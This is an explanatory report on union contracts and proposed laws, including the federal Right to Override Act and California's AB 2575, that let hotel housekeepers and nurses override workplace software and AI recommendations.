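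UpKeep's records can help workers too. When a guest reported a suitcase missing, a front office manager used the records to find the bellman who had moved the guest's bags. The bellman said he had loaded everything, and the guest then found the suitcase in the trunk of his own car.

The researchers recommend that unions use their contracts to make sure managers learn to expect overrides, "rather than perceiving these actions as insubordination." They also call self-sequencing a clear example of human input that improves operations. Their interviews make this claim plausible, but they did not measure cleaning times, walking distances or injuries. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other hotels. One of the paper's nine authors works for UNITE HERE.

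### What the housekeepers did not win

The Las Vegas union got the hotels to turn off the app's GPS tracking, but the app still records how long Roldan takes to clean each room and travel to the next. "Maybe for management everything is better," she told Proof News, "but we don't like to be monitored." A manager could also use these times to criticize her choice of route without mentioning the order of the rooms.

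Control over the order of rooms does not reduce the amount of work. Luz Nuñez, who uses HotSOS at a resort near Palm Springs, California, would still have to earn 420 credits a day, each worth roughly a minute, even if she could reorder her list. When a guest did not want service, she used to spend the spare time cleaning the next room more thoroughly. Now she logs the refusal and the app gives her another room. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," she told Proof News. She said she records her ten-minute breaks but works through them because she is afraid of missing the quota.

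Control over the order of rooms does not change which rooms are on the list. In October 2023, about a year after the first agreements, the Culinary Union published an account by a Las Vegas housekeeper who said she was constantly sent to different floors so that she had enough checkouts to clean. She said moving between floors was hard on her body and that some colleagues cried from pain at the end of their shifts. Her account accompanied a union survey of 1,846 housekeepers at MGM, Caesars and Wynn properties. CMM's *Survey of Las Vegas Room Attendants Reveals Current Challenges* (2023) linked the difficult conditions to the loss of a rule requiring daily room cleaning.

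If hotels stop cleaning stayovers every day, a housekeeper's list fills up with checkouts, and she has few lighter rooms to clean between them. Her day can then be exhausting even if she chooses the order. *Las Vegas hotel workers’ tentative contract deal increases pay, cuts workloads* (Yamat, 2023) reports that the deal the union reached the following month restored daily cleaning and cut workloads. For this housekeeper, those terms may have mattered more than the right to choose her order.

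### The case for the app

Amadeus, which sells HotSOS Housekeeping, claims in a promotional video that the product raised housekeepers' productivity "by double digits" and saves hotels an average of $166 per room per year. That would be about $500,000 a year for a 3,000-room resort. Amadeus did not respond to Proof News' request for comment.

Even if the savings figure is right, hotels may not need to dictate the order of rooms to achieve it. Amadeus attributes the savings to cleaning more rooms, preventing incidents and printing less paper. A hotel can stop printing lists, and probably prevent just as many incidents, while letting housekeepers plan their own routes. Only the savings from cleaning more rooms might depend on the order, and Amadeus does not say how much of the $166 comes from them.

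Some housekeepers like the app. Flores, who gave only her last name and works at the resort near Palm Springs, told Proof News that she finds it handy for seeing her daily assignments in one list, reaching her supervisor and requesting items such as bedsheets. She also said that she will rush to a room if she gets an instruction in the app to do so. The Carnegie Mellon-led review also mentions housekeepers who preferred one screen to several papers. Housekeepers would keep these benefits under an agreement like the one in Las Vegas.

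The union also has a stake in its claim that the app made hotels less efficient. The union and Amadeus may be measuring different things. An app that sends a housekeeper across the building for one urgent room can get a guest into that room sooner but reduce the number of rooms she cleans that day.

No independent before-and-after study of the Las Vegas agreements appears to exist. The Carnegie Mellon-led review, which drew on 320 papers, found little evidence of how these systems affect hotel workers. The Russell Sage Foundation, which also describes the research as limited, has given $75,000 to five academics from the same group for interviews and a national survey of housekeepers. A survey can show whether housekeepers who choose their own room order report less pain, but unionized hotels also differ in pay and workload, so it will be harder to tell whether the order is the reason.

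Hotels that kept their records from before the agreements could answer part of the question by comparing travel times and rooms cleaned before and after. According to UNITE HERE, a full-time housekeeper can generate 5,000 cells of data a month in these programs. The union wants limits on how long employers keep such data, and wants workers or their representatives to be able to review and correct it.

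### Beyond Las Vegas

Ben Begleiter, a research director at UNITE HERE, told Proof News that other hotel unions have "used the Vegas language as a template to start the bargaining." The union's broader right to negotiate over technology covered about 25 percent of its members by the end of 2019, over half by November 2023 and over two-thirds by October 2025. *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute page introducing the union's September 2026 report on its program, counts more than one hundred midcycle negotiations.

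Most of those members have a right to bargain, which is different from a right to override AI recommendations. The negotiations have also covered many other technologies. At a large technology company, for example, delivery drivers turned a system that monitored their driving from a source of discipline into a coaching program. The Detroit casino agreement announced in UNITE HERE's *Historic Tentative Agreement Reached between Unions and Detroit Casinos* included terms for workers laid off because of new technology.

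In 2026, New York's hotel workers won a right to bargain over new technology. Their previous industry-wide agreement let employers introduce it unilaterally. The new agreement, which runs from July 2026 to June 2034, requires employers to give 120 days' notice and bargain first, according to *Enhanced job security*, a summary for members by the workers' union, the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council. The summary does not mention room order, and hotels that must bargain do not have to agree, so a New York housekeeper who wants to choose her own sequence still needs her union to win that term. That may be harder where the app is already in use, because the notice rule applies when a hotel wants to introduce something new.

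## What do nurses' union contracts say about overruling AI?

Nurses' contracts that mention AI usually promise the union information about new technology or a chance to discuss it. Some add that technology should not limit a nurse's clinical judgment. Only a few let nurses depart from the instructions of a tool or protocol. The clearest recent example comes from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital in Manhattan, where more than 4,000 nurses ended a six-week strike in February 2026.

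Most of this language is new. The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) says more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals won AI safeguards for the first time in that round of bargaining. In November, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had also won AI safeguards for the first time.

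Unions call all these terms "safeguards" or "guardrails." Some govern how a hospital introduces a tool, and others govern what a nurse may do when the tool is wrong about her patient. A contract can include many terms of the first kind without giving nurses the right to override a tool.

### A say before the tool arrives

Nurses at Munson Medical Center in Traverse City, Michigan, ratified a contract in June 2026 that requires the hospital to notify their union of new AI technology and meet with nurses about it. Megan Slater, a nurse on the bargaining team, said the nurses had not won the power to "flat out deny" a tool, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Munson nurses ratify new 3-year deal, after months without a contract* (2026). They can ask for proper education and question whether the tool is appropriate. Megan Brown, Munson's chief communications officer, called this a "seat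 at the table."

Advance notice of new AI can prevent some problems that nurses would otherwise have to fix by overriding it. In Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026), James Walker, another member of the bargaining committee, worried about software that pulls in a blood pressure reading when the cuff isn't on the patient properly. The hospital had not yet bought AI diagnostic tools for nursing at the time. If the union hears about such software before Munson installs it, nurses can ask that one of them confirm each reading. Munson can refuse, and its duty to give notice would not then entitle a nurse to ignore the software. The union says the contract also protects nurses' voices in patient care, which may help a nurse who ignores the software, depending on the wording.

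In 2025, South Shore University Hospital on Long Island agreed that its nurses may review AI that could affect them and make recommendations before and during its introduction, according to NYSNA's *Northwell/South Shore University Hospital Nurses Ratify Contract That Protects Patient Care*. Reviewing AI during its introduction is useful because nurses often discover what is wrong with an alert only after it has gone off for a few hundred patients. The hospital still decides what to do with the recommendations.

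The 2024 nurses' contract at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, may let the union veto the use of AI. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that the hospital can't use AI without union approval, and attributes this to National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union. But the union described a weaker right when nurses ratified contracts at Mission and 16 other hospitals owned by the HCA chain. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* quotes the union's statement that nurses would "have a say in the implementation of new technology." The union would probably have announced a veto if it had won one, so the weaker description is safer, unless Mission's nurses negotiated an extra term of their own.

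Even a union's power to veto an AI tool would not give nurses the right to override it. If the union approved a sepsis alert, the nurse on duty would still need permission to disregard it. But the union could use its veto to get her that permission by approving the alert only if nurses may disregard it.

### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital operator, negotiated its AI terms in August 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and reprinted the text in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). They call the agreement a landmark, though Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in AI decisions before bargaining began.

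The Kaiser agreement creates a task force with five members from labor and five from management. Kaiser will share its plans for technology that affects two or more of its regional markets, and the task force can make recommendations but cannot block a tool. It can also discuss how Kaiser uses AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. Separately, more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers will get training and a way to propose their own uses of AI, but they cannot block a tool either.

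The sentence on patient care is the important one for a nurse who disagrees with an AI tool. It requires AI to complement clinical judgment and calls for "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate." The agreement does not specify who may intervene or who decides when intervening is appropriate. A nurse could argue that she may intervene, but Kaiser could answer that it is enough for a physician or manager to be able to. The text contains no protection from discipline.

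This vagueness probably reflects a real disagreement. Kochan and colleagues report that in more than 150 hours of talks, both sides considered protecting professional judgment essential but differed somewhat on what that meant in practice. Words such as "as appropriate" let negotiators agree on a principle and leave its application to later disputes.

Kaiser must also inform the union of new AI that monitors productivity or performance. This requirement could alert the union to software that counts how often each nurse departs from a recommendation, but it does not stop managers from using the count. In *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient*, Johnson (2026) reported in July that nurses who answer advice and triage calls say monitoring threatens their duty of care to patients. Kaiser also bargains with unions outside the Alliance, so the agreement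 may not cover all of these nurses.

Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives "less attention to guardrails to protect employees," perhaps because local contracts deal with those. At least one does. In Kaiser's Northwest region, the employer may not require staff to follow a practice "contrary to established standards for professional practice," according to AFT's *Bargaining Resource* (2024), a collection of contract language from the American Federation of Teachers, which also represents health workers. The clause does not mention AI, but it would apply equally to software, a written protocol or a supervisor's order, which makes it more useful to a nurse than the national agreement's sentence about intervening. However, she would have to show that following the tool breached professional standards, and giving a second-best treatment usually doesn't breach them.

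### Promises about clinical judgment

In 2025, nurses at Stanford's hospitals won a contract clause under which "the use of technology should not limit a Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment." The quotation comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Trotskyist publication hostile to most union leaderships, which criticized the contract as too weak. The California Nurses Association has sought similar language for years. In the version that National Nurses United summarizes for members, technology "shall not limit" a nurse's scope of practice, including the full exercise of her judgment. The wording could matter in a dispute because "shall" creates a duty, while a hospital can present "should" as an aspiration.

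A nurse can use either version to defend an override, but she has to argue that a hospital limits her judgment if it punishes her for exercising it. The hospital would respond that she was free to form and voice a judgment, and that it disciplined her for disobeying an order.

The NewYork-Presbyterian contract lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use her clinical judgment, according to *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026). Schreiber writes for the World Socialist Web Site and thinks the union betrayed its members, so he had no reason to exaggerate what it won. But he paraphrases the contract, and a short qualifier in the actual text, such as "consistent with hospital policy," would change the meaning considerably. He does not mention protection from discipline. NYSNA announced that its August 2026 contract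 at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist hospital also has "provisions to protect RN clinical judgement."

Stanford's contract contains a plainer right in its section on staffing. The hospital sets staffing using professional judgment, patients' acuity scores and tables of staffing levels. The resource nurse, who coordinates a unit's staff, may "use judgment in adjusting staffing levels," according to another article on the World Socialist Web Site. If the software scores a unit as quiet but she sees two patients getting worse, she may adjust the staffing. The article objects that nurses have no concrete way to challenge dangerous understaffing. The right to adjust staffing also does little for patients if the hospital has no spare nurse to send.

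The table ranks these clauses from weakest to strongest for a nurse who wants to depart from a tool's output.

| Contract | What the nurses won | Is it a right to override? |
|---|---|---|
| Munson, 2026 | Notice and a meeting | No |
| South Shore, 2025 | Review and recommendations | No |
| Mission, 2024 | A say in new technology, or possibly a veto | No |
| Kaiser and the Alliance, 2025 | An "ability to intervene, as appropriate" | Unclear |
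| Stanford, 2025 | Technology should not limit clinical judgment | Only by implication |
| Kaiser Northwest | No duty to follow practices that breach professional standards | Yes, in serious cases |
| Stanford staffing clause | Resource nurse may adjust staffing levels | Yes, for staffing |
| NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026 | A nurse who disagrees with AI may use her judgment | Yes, as Schreiber describes it |

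To use this right, nurses also need a control that lets them override the AI, and these clauses do not promise one. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members by National Nurses United, 29 percent said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgment, according to Healthcare Brew. The respondents belong to a union that campaigns on the issue, so the share among all nurses may be different.

### What the unions ask for

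In its magazine, National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, demands that clinicians have an explicit right "to override decisions made by A.I." and use their own judgment within their scope of practice. A union can propose this at any hospital, but it binds the hospital only after management agrees.

AFT has gone further and drafted contract language for its local unions to propose. One section makes the health professional responsible for clinical decisions "even if such decisions depart from the guidance proffered by generative AI systems." Another bars the employer from using AI-generated data "for any reason as a basis for disciplinary actions." A third forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns.

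The draft protects a nurse who complains about a tool and keeps the tool's data out of her disciplinary file, but it still does not expressly forbid the hospital to punish her for overruling the tool. A supervisor who saw her ignore an alert could report her without using any AI data. The union would then have to argue that the hospital can't hold her responsible for a decision and also punish her for making it.

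The draft's definition of AI could also cause disputes, because it covers systems that learn patterns from data but leaves out "traditional AI" programmed for a specific function. Some sepsis alerts follow fixed rules, such as a temperature and a heart rate above set limits. A nurse faces the same problem when one of these alerts is wrong, but the hospital could claim that the clause doesn't apply. Unions can avoid this dispute by writing "software" instead of "AI."

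### A grievance from start to finish

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to give a dialysis patient the fluids that a sepsis protocol called for. Suppose that a unionized hospital had given him a written warning for insubordination, and that his contract had a clause like NewYork-Presbyterian's and the usual rule that the employer needs just cause for discipline.

Hart's union representative would file a grievance, often within a couple of weeks because most contracts set a short deadline. The representative would argue that the warning broke both the clinical judgment clause and the just cause rule, and ask the hospital to withdraw it. The union would also request the alert, the protocol, the patient's chart (with private details protected) and the records of other nurses who had deviated from the protocol. If the hospital had tolerated those deviations, its case against Hart would be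 weaker.

A nurse manager would hear the grievance first, then probably someone more senior in human resources. If both turned it down, the union would, under most contracts, decide whether to go to arbitration. Arbitration is expensive, and some unions drop cases they expect to lose, as the union did with James Brown, the Detroit driver with the faulty brakes.

At the hearing, the hospital would rely on the management-rights clause. Most union contracts have one, and it typically reserves the employer's right to direct staff, set procedures and choose equipment. The union would point to the clinical judgment clause. Arbitrators try to give effect to every part of a contract and generally treat a specific term as an exception to a general one. So the hospital could choose the alert and write the protocol, but Hart could override the alert's recommendation for a particular patient.

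The hospital's best reply would be that the clause covers only disagreement with AI, and that Hart's order came from a charge nurse following a protocol that physicians had approved. The union would answer that the alert triggered the protocol, and that the clause would protect nobody if a supervisor could get around it by repeating the software's output. The union's reading makes more sense of the clause, but an arbitrator could side with the hospital. Extending the clause to cover any recommendation "and any protocol or order based on it" would settle the matter in advance.

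Hart saw the dialysis catheter and explained the danger, and a physician ordered something else. Those facts would support the usual safety exception to "obey now, grieve later," even if the arbitrator read the clause narrowly. A nurse whose reasons were less obvious would depend much more on the clause's wording.

The same facts could produce a different result under a different clause. Under Munson's notice requirement, an arbitrator could decide whether the hospital had told the union about the alert, but if the hospital had not, that alone would not excuse Hart's refusal. Under the Kaiser Northwest clause, the union would call an experienced nurse or physician to testify that giving this patient a large volume of fluid breached professional standards.

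Some older contracts refer to the American Nurses Association's code of ethics. At Ashtabula County Medical Center in Ohio, the contract recognizes a nurse's right to follow the code, and either side may present it to the arbitrator, who must treat it as one factor among others. The Ohio State University's hospitals also endorse a nurse's right to subscribe to the code, but the union accepts that it governs neither the hospitals nor their employees. AFT reprints both clauses. Hart could cite the code in arbitration at Ashtabula, but at Ohio State the hospital could respond that the union has agreed the code doesn't govern it.

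Nurses can prepare for such a hearing before anyone disciplines them. National Nurses United tells members to fill in an assignment despite objection (ADO) form when a technology threatens a patient's safety or forces them into a rigid predefined model. The form gives the union a dated record of the problem. It is mainly for nurses who accept an assignment under protest, so it does not itself permit them to refuse.

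### What an arbitrator can order

If Hart won, the arbitrator could order the hospital to withdraw the warning and remove it from his file. If the hospital had suspended him, he could get back pay, and if it had fired him, the arbitrator could reinstate him with his seniority intact. Arbitrators also compromise, so one who thought Hart was right about the patient but wrong to argue in front of her might reduce a dismissal to a short suspension.

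An arbitrator can usually also declare that the employer broke the contract and order it to stop. But most contracts don't let an arbitrator add terms, so she could not make the hospital install a cancel button on the alert unless the hospital had promised one. This is a good reason to put the override control in the contract.

Contracts can specify stronger remedies. Earlier contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai in New York introduced fast arbitration of staffing disputes and possible financial penalties payable to nurses, according to NYSNA. Under similar enforcement terms, nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian won almost $400,000 in February 2026 after tracking unsafe staffing for months, as reported in NYSNA's *Victory! NYP Nurses Reach Tentative Agreement After 6 Weeks on Strike!* (2026).

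That award concerned the number of nurses on duty, so the union could compare the number the contract required with the number who worked. A breach of a promise about judgment is harder to prove, because a nurse who overrides a tool has to explain a clinical decision, often without knowing what would have happened if she had followed the tool. Most of the AI clauses also date from 2025 or 2026, so arbitrators have had little time to interpret them.

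Employers can delay payment even after a union wins. According to Schreiber, the hospital appealed the staffing award and refused to pay while the appeal was pending. Employers can also delay a case earlier by objecting to the arbitrators a union proposes. The new contract at Brooklyn Methodist prevents the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a practice that NYSNA says had significantly slowed grievances there. That term may help a nurse who has lost her job over an override more than better contract language on AI would.

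### Why employers refuse

Some employers will not agree to any limit. When a union proposed language on AI, Harvard University responded with a *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that would let it use AI "in its sole discretion." The union would withdraw its proposal but could raise concerns at a joint committee. If AI directly affected working conditions, Harvard would discuss the effects and bargain over them only as far as federal labor law already required. An almost identical text from August 2025 is labeled "University," which suggests that the memo was management's offer and that Harvard held to it for most of a year.

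The memo concerns a university's staff, but a hospital could make the same offer. That offer would protect nurses less than Munson's contract does, because the hospital would not have to tell the union about a new tool before using it.

Harvard's memo gives no reason beyond management rights, but Kaiser's managers gave several during their talks. They wanted to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive, and they doubted workers could take part from the earliest stage because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organization made their own technology decisions. Some also told Kochan and colleagues privately that existing joint committees produced little of value. These are objections to consulting workers, and a nurse who overrides an alert for one patient neither reveals confidential plans nor delays a purchase.

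Ohio State's contract suggests a more relevant objection, since it states that the hospitals are by law "ultimately responsible for all patient care" performed there. A hospital that is responsible for mistakes wants to control how its staff treat patients, and it writes protocols partly because nurses' judgment varies. This is a fair argument for requiring a nurse who departs from a protocol to give a reason and tell a physician, but a weaker one for punishing her when her reason is sound.

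Munson's chief nursing officer, Jenn Standfest, told Interlochen Public Radio that AI could ease two challenges that fuel burnout by reducing paperwork and supporting clinical decisions. Nurses might well want both benefits, and a right to override AI would not deprive the hospital of either unless nurses often rejected good advice.

### Overriding a tool and keeping a job

Nurses also bargain over job losses from AI, which a clause about their judgment does little to prevent. At NewYork-Presbyterian, if AI directly reduces the number of employees, management and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith" ways to avoid the reduction, according to Schreiber, but management does not have to keep the jobs.

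Nurses can overrule an AI program only while the hospital employs them to check its work. Montefiore's nurses ratified a contract with AI safeguards in February 2026, as NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026) announced. On May 6, a union representative told 12 utilization review nurses, who assess whether patients' care is medically necessary, that the hospital planned to eliminate their positions. One of them, whom The Real News Network identifies as Shuler, said the nurses had not received proper notice and could not believe a machine could replace decades of clinical judgment.

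### How far these contracts reach

The UC Berkeley Labor Center maintains an inventory of union contract terms on technology, compiled by Lisa Kresge. It contains provisions from more than 175 agreements, found in a review of over 500 contracts, according to DAIR Institute's *Contract Language*. The unions that negotiated them represent public-sector workers, nurses and professional sports teams, among others, according to Equitable Growth. The terms range from rights and protections to rules for introducing technology, so many don't concern overriding it.

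Most American workers have no union contract. About 10 percent of wage and salary workers, and about 6 percent of those in the private sector, belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

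## What would an American override law require, and what has been enacted?

Neither Congress nor any state appears to have given workers in general a legal right to override software. The bills that come closest cover health care. Two U.S. senators introduced the Right to Override Act in October 2025. California's legislature passed a narrower bill, AB 2575, in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. That day he also announced that he had signed two laws that don't go as far: AB 1979, on clinicians' judgment, and SB 947, on the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

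### Who the federal bill would cover

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Right to Override Act with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day, and it has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. Senate bill would cover almost anyone who needs a license, registration or certificate to provide health care, including school nurses, home health aides, and physicians who admit patients to a hospital that does not employ them. It would also cover people who decide for an insurer whether to pay for care. That might include the case managers at naviHealth, who had to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of an algorithm's projection. The company denies using the algorithm to make coverage decisions,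 but case managers with a nursing license would probably qualify anyway.

The bill also defines software broadly, including both systems based on clinical guidelines and systems that learn patterns from data. It would therefore cover simple alerts with fixed rules, which the AFT union's draft contract language may leave out.

Acuity scores would probably count as well, since the definition is not limited to diagnosis and treatment. A nurse could decide that a patient needs more attention than the score indicates, but she could not necessarily call in another nurse, because the bill protects only decisions within her scope of practice. The bill would not protect housekeepers or delivery drivers.

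### What employers would have to do

A hospital or insurer that uses decision software would have to adopt an override policy and follow it. The policy would have to let professionals override the software when they judge it appropriate for the patient or when it is necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. For example, a professional could override a tool because it gave patients of one race lower priority than other patients with the same symptoms.

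The bill requires overrides to be timely, so a system that held a worker's decision until a manager approved it the next morning would probably break that rule. The bill does not specify a button or any other override control. Employers would have to provide training on when an override is appropriate, the software's limitations and possible biases, and how its developer built it. Hospitals may find the last topic difficult to cover, because vendors often keep such details secret.

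Each employer would need a committee on the software, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a place for any union. It would meet at least every three months, advise on the override policy, and report problems. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them, as Kaiser Permanente can reject those of its own AI task force. The committee could still be useful. For example, if it heard complaints about the same bad alert from six wards, it could ask the hospital to fix the alert so that nurses wouldn't have to override it for each patient.

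The policy would also have to ban sharing "override data" about an identifiable professional, including the audit logs that software keeps automatically. A hospital could still learn that its staff reject most of an alert's warnings. But it could not share a report on a night shift with only two nurses, because readers could identify them. The bill makes exceptions for explaining a decision to a patient and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law.

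This part of the bill needs clearer wording. It does not stop employers from collecting the data, and it does not define "sharing." If a hospital's technology department sends a nurse's override count to her manager, it is unclear whether that is sharing or the hospital using its own records. The exceptions also do not clearly include a hospital's internal quality review. If a physician habitually dismisses sound warnings about drug interactions, the hospital may have a good reason to show her record to a panel of other physicians, and the bill should make clear whether it can.

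### Two departments and the courts

Under the bill, the Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the duties concerning policy, training, committees and data, through the office that handles medical privacy complaints. The Department of Labor would enforce the ban on punishing professionals for overriding software. It could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat violation.

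A professional could also sue in federal court over retaliation, without waiting for the Department of Labor to act. The court could award up to three times her losses and order the employer to take her back while the case continued. Without temporary reinstatement, a nurse who has lost her income may have to settle or give up. She could sue even if she had signed an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. She could not bring this kind of suit merely because the hospital had failed to train her, though a state attorney general could sue over that.

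If she won, the court could add $5,000 to $20,000 for each time her employer punished her for an override. The range rises to $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who exercises or tries to exercise a right under the bill, or who complains about a violation. An override is arguably the exercise of such a right, so her lawyer would probably claim both amounts. Because the bill covers attempts, it could also protect a nurse who asked to depart from a recommendation and gave in when her supervisor refused.

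For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a whistleblower law for airline workers. The worker must show that her protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway.

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient the fluids a sepsis protocol called for, could have used this rule if his hospital had disciplined him. If the hospital had said it was warning him for arguing with the charge nurse in front of a patient, Hart would have had to show only that his refusal was part of the reason. The hospital would then have had to prove it would have given the same warning to a nurse who argued just as loudly about something else.

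The bill would not protect a professional from a malpractice claim. It would leave state laws and collective agreements in place, so a union could still negotiate stronger terms.

### How California's bill shrank

Liz Ortega, a Democrat who chairs the California Assembly's labor committee, introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 after hearing growing concerns from health care workers, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation as the bill's sponsors, which in California means the outside groups that promote it.

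The March version of AB 2575 banned retaliation against a worker who overrode a tool or asked to override it (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). An early version also barred employers from using technology to "replace or limit" a worker's professional judgment in patient care (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). This second ban could have applied to a hospital that set up its software so that a nurse had no choice, even if it punished nobody.

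By late April, the California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) no longer banned retaliation against workers for asking to override a tool. It would still have required health facilities to notify workers that they could override one. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 15 on May 27.

In June, lawmakers replaced the notice about overriding with a right to information on request (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026). A nurse could have asked for a list of the decision tools in use and a summary of each tool's purpose, known risks and testing. She could have learned, for example, that the developer had not tested a sepsis alert on dialysis patients.

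The final text contained neither the notice nor the right to information, so it would have protected nurses without requiring anyone to tell them about the protection.

The bill fell short in the Senate on August 28, when 18 senators voted for it, 10 voted against it and 12 did not vote. It needed 21 votes. The Senate then agreed unanimously to hold another vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). It passed the bill on August 31, and the Assembly approved the Senate's changes the same day by 51 to 16, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). Overturning a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly.

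### What the final text protected

The final version of AB 2575 declared it California's public policy that workers providing direct patient care be free to use their professional judgment. Even without the rest of the bill, a California nurse could have quoted that declaration in court to challenge her firing. Pauline Kirk, whose Missouri hospital fired her after she tried to save a dying patient, had to persuade a court that the state's nursing law expressed such a policy.

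The bill then banned retaliation against a worker "based solely on" her override of, or reliance on, a clinical decision support system. The federal bill lacks the protection for reliance, which matters because if a nurse follows an alert and the patient gets worse, her hospital may blame her for not overriding it. If an employer can punish her for either choice, it can blame her whenever something goes wrong.

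The word "solely" removes much of this protection. If a hospital disciplined Hart for refusing the fluids and also for his tone, it could argue that the override was not the only reason. Under the federal bill's rule for complaints to the Department of Labor, the override would only have to be one of the reasons for the punishment. Hospitals can usually find a second reason, such as a late chart entry or a failure to call a supervisor, so this word could decide many cases.

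The bill's definition of clinical decision support was also narrower than the federal one, covering AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. An alert based on fixed rules might not count as AI, and a score used only for staffing might not count as clinical.

The final version handled protocols better than the federal bill did. Nurses would still have had to follow their employer's written policies, except any that required workers to accept a tool's output or forbade them to override it. Lawmakers evidently saw that a hospital could otherwise defeat the bill by adopting such a policy.

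The two rules could still conflict in Hart's case. His hospital could argue that its protocol set out how nurses should treat suspected sepsis and did not require them to accept the software's output. Hart could answer that the software's flag triggered the protocol automatically, so following the protocol meant accepting the flag. His reading fits the purpose of the exception, but the bill would have been clearer if its drafters had mentioned protocols triggered by an output.

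A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. The Commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or go to court. The text did not expressly give the worker her own right to sue.

### What nurses and hospitals argued

California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) describes how hospitals and clinics are building AI into patient records, staffing systems and decision tools. The union called the bill "commonsense safeguards" and wanted nurses to be able to override these tools without retaliation. National Nurses United, its national affiliate, also stressed that developers and hospitals should not be able to escape responsibility for harm, an issue that a separate part of the bill addressed.

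A coalition of hospitals, physicians, insurers and life sciences companies opposed the bill. The coalition warned in its letter to the Senate, California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review or supervision. It also warned that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's mistake with discipline or peer review, in which other clinicians examine her work.

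These concerns are serious but exaggerated. Under the final text, a nurse would still have had to stay within her scope of practice and meet the standard of care, which is the care a competent nurse would give in the same circumstances. If she ignored a correct sepsis alert because she had not looked at the patient, the hospital could have disciplined her for failing to assess him, but not merely for departing from the software's recommendation.

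After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* said the bill would have banned adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed." That is partly right, because the bill would have stopped a hospital from punishing a nurse solely for an override that turned out badly, as reasonable decisions sometimes do. It would not have protected careless treatment. The hospitals have a point about cost, because any nurse disciplined for a clinical mistake that involved software could have filed a complaint, and the hospital would have had to defend its reasons.

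In its letter, the coalition assures senators that health care professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility," yet it objects to letting them "subjectively determine" whether to use a tool's output in a patient's care. The coalition may mean that professionals retain oversight as a group and that no single nurse should make the final decision. If so, the two sides disagree about who should settle a dispute at the bedside, and the coalition's assurance obscures this.

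The coalition said the bill's disclosure forms were written as if every tool were a modern AI model, so hospitals with older software would have to fill in categories that made no sense for it. It also said the costs would fall hardest on hospitals that serve poor patients. Lawmakers responded by dropping the disclosure duties.

### The reason for the veto

Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message. He objected that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac. The message did not discuss the bill's liability provisions for harm to patients.

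The bill's final text was meant to prevent this problem. The Commissioner had to determine why the employer had punished the worker, but she did not have to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care. She could consider evidence of other reasons for the punishment, and her ruling would not settle a malpractice case or a complaint to a licensing board.

Investigators can often establish an employer's reason without medical training. Suppose a hospital fires a nurse and says her care was dangerous. The Commissioner could check whether the hospital asked any clinician to review the case before firing her, how it treated other nurses who made the same decision when no software was involved, and what managers' messages said about the dismissal. If managers complained about her override rate and never mentioned the patient, it is fairly clear that the hospital fired her for overriding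 the software.

Whistleblower law often separates the question of whether an employer retaliated from the question of whether it broke a safety rule. When an airline fires a mechanic who reported a safety problem, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, investigates the firing, and the Federal Aviation Administration investigates the aircraft. The mechanic needs a reasonable belief that the airline was breaking a safety rule, but does not have to prove that the plane was unsafe. California's Labor Commissioner already handles complaints from workers who say their employer punished them for refusing to do something illegal, and those cases can depend on technical rules in any industry.

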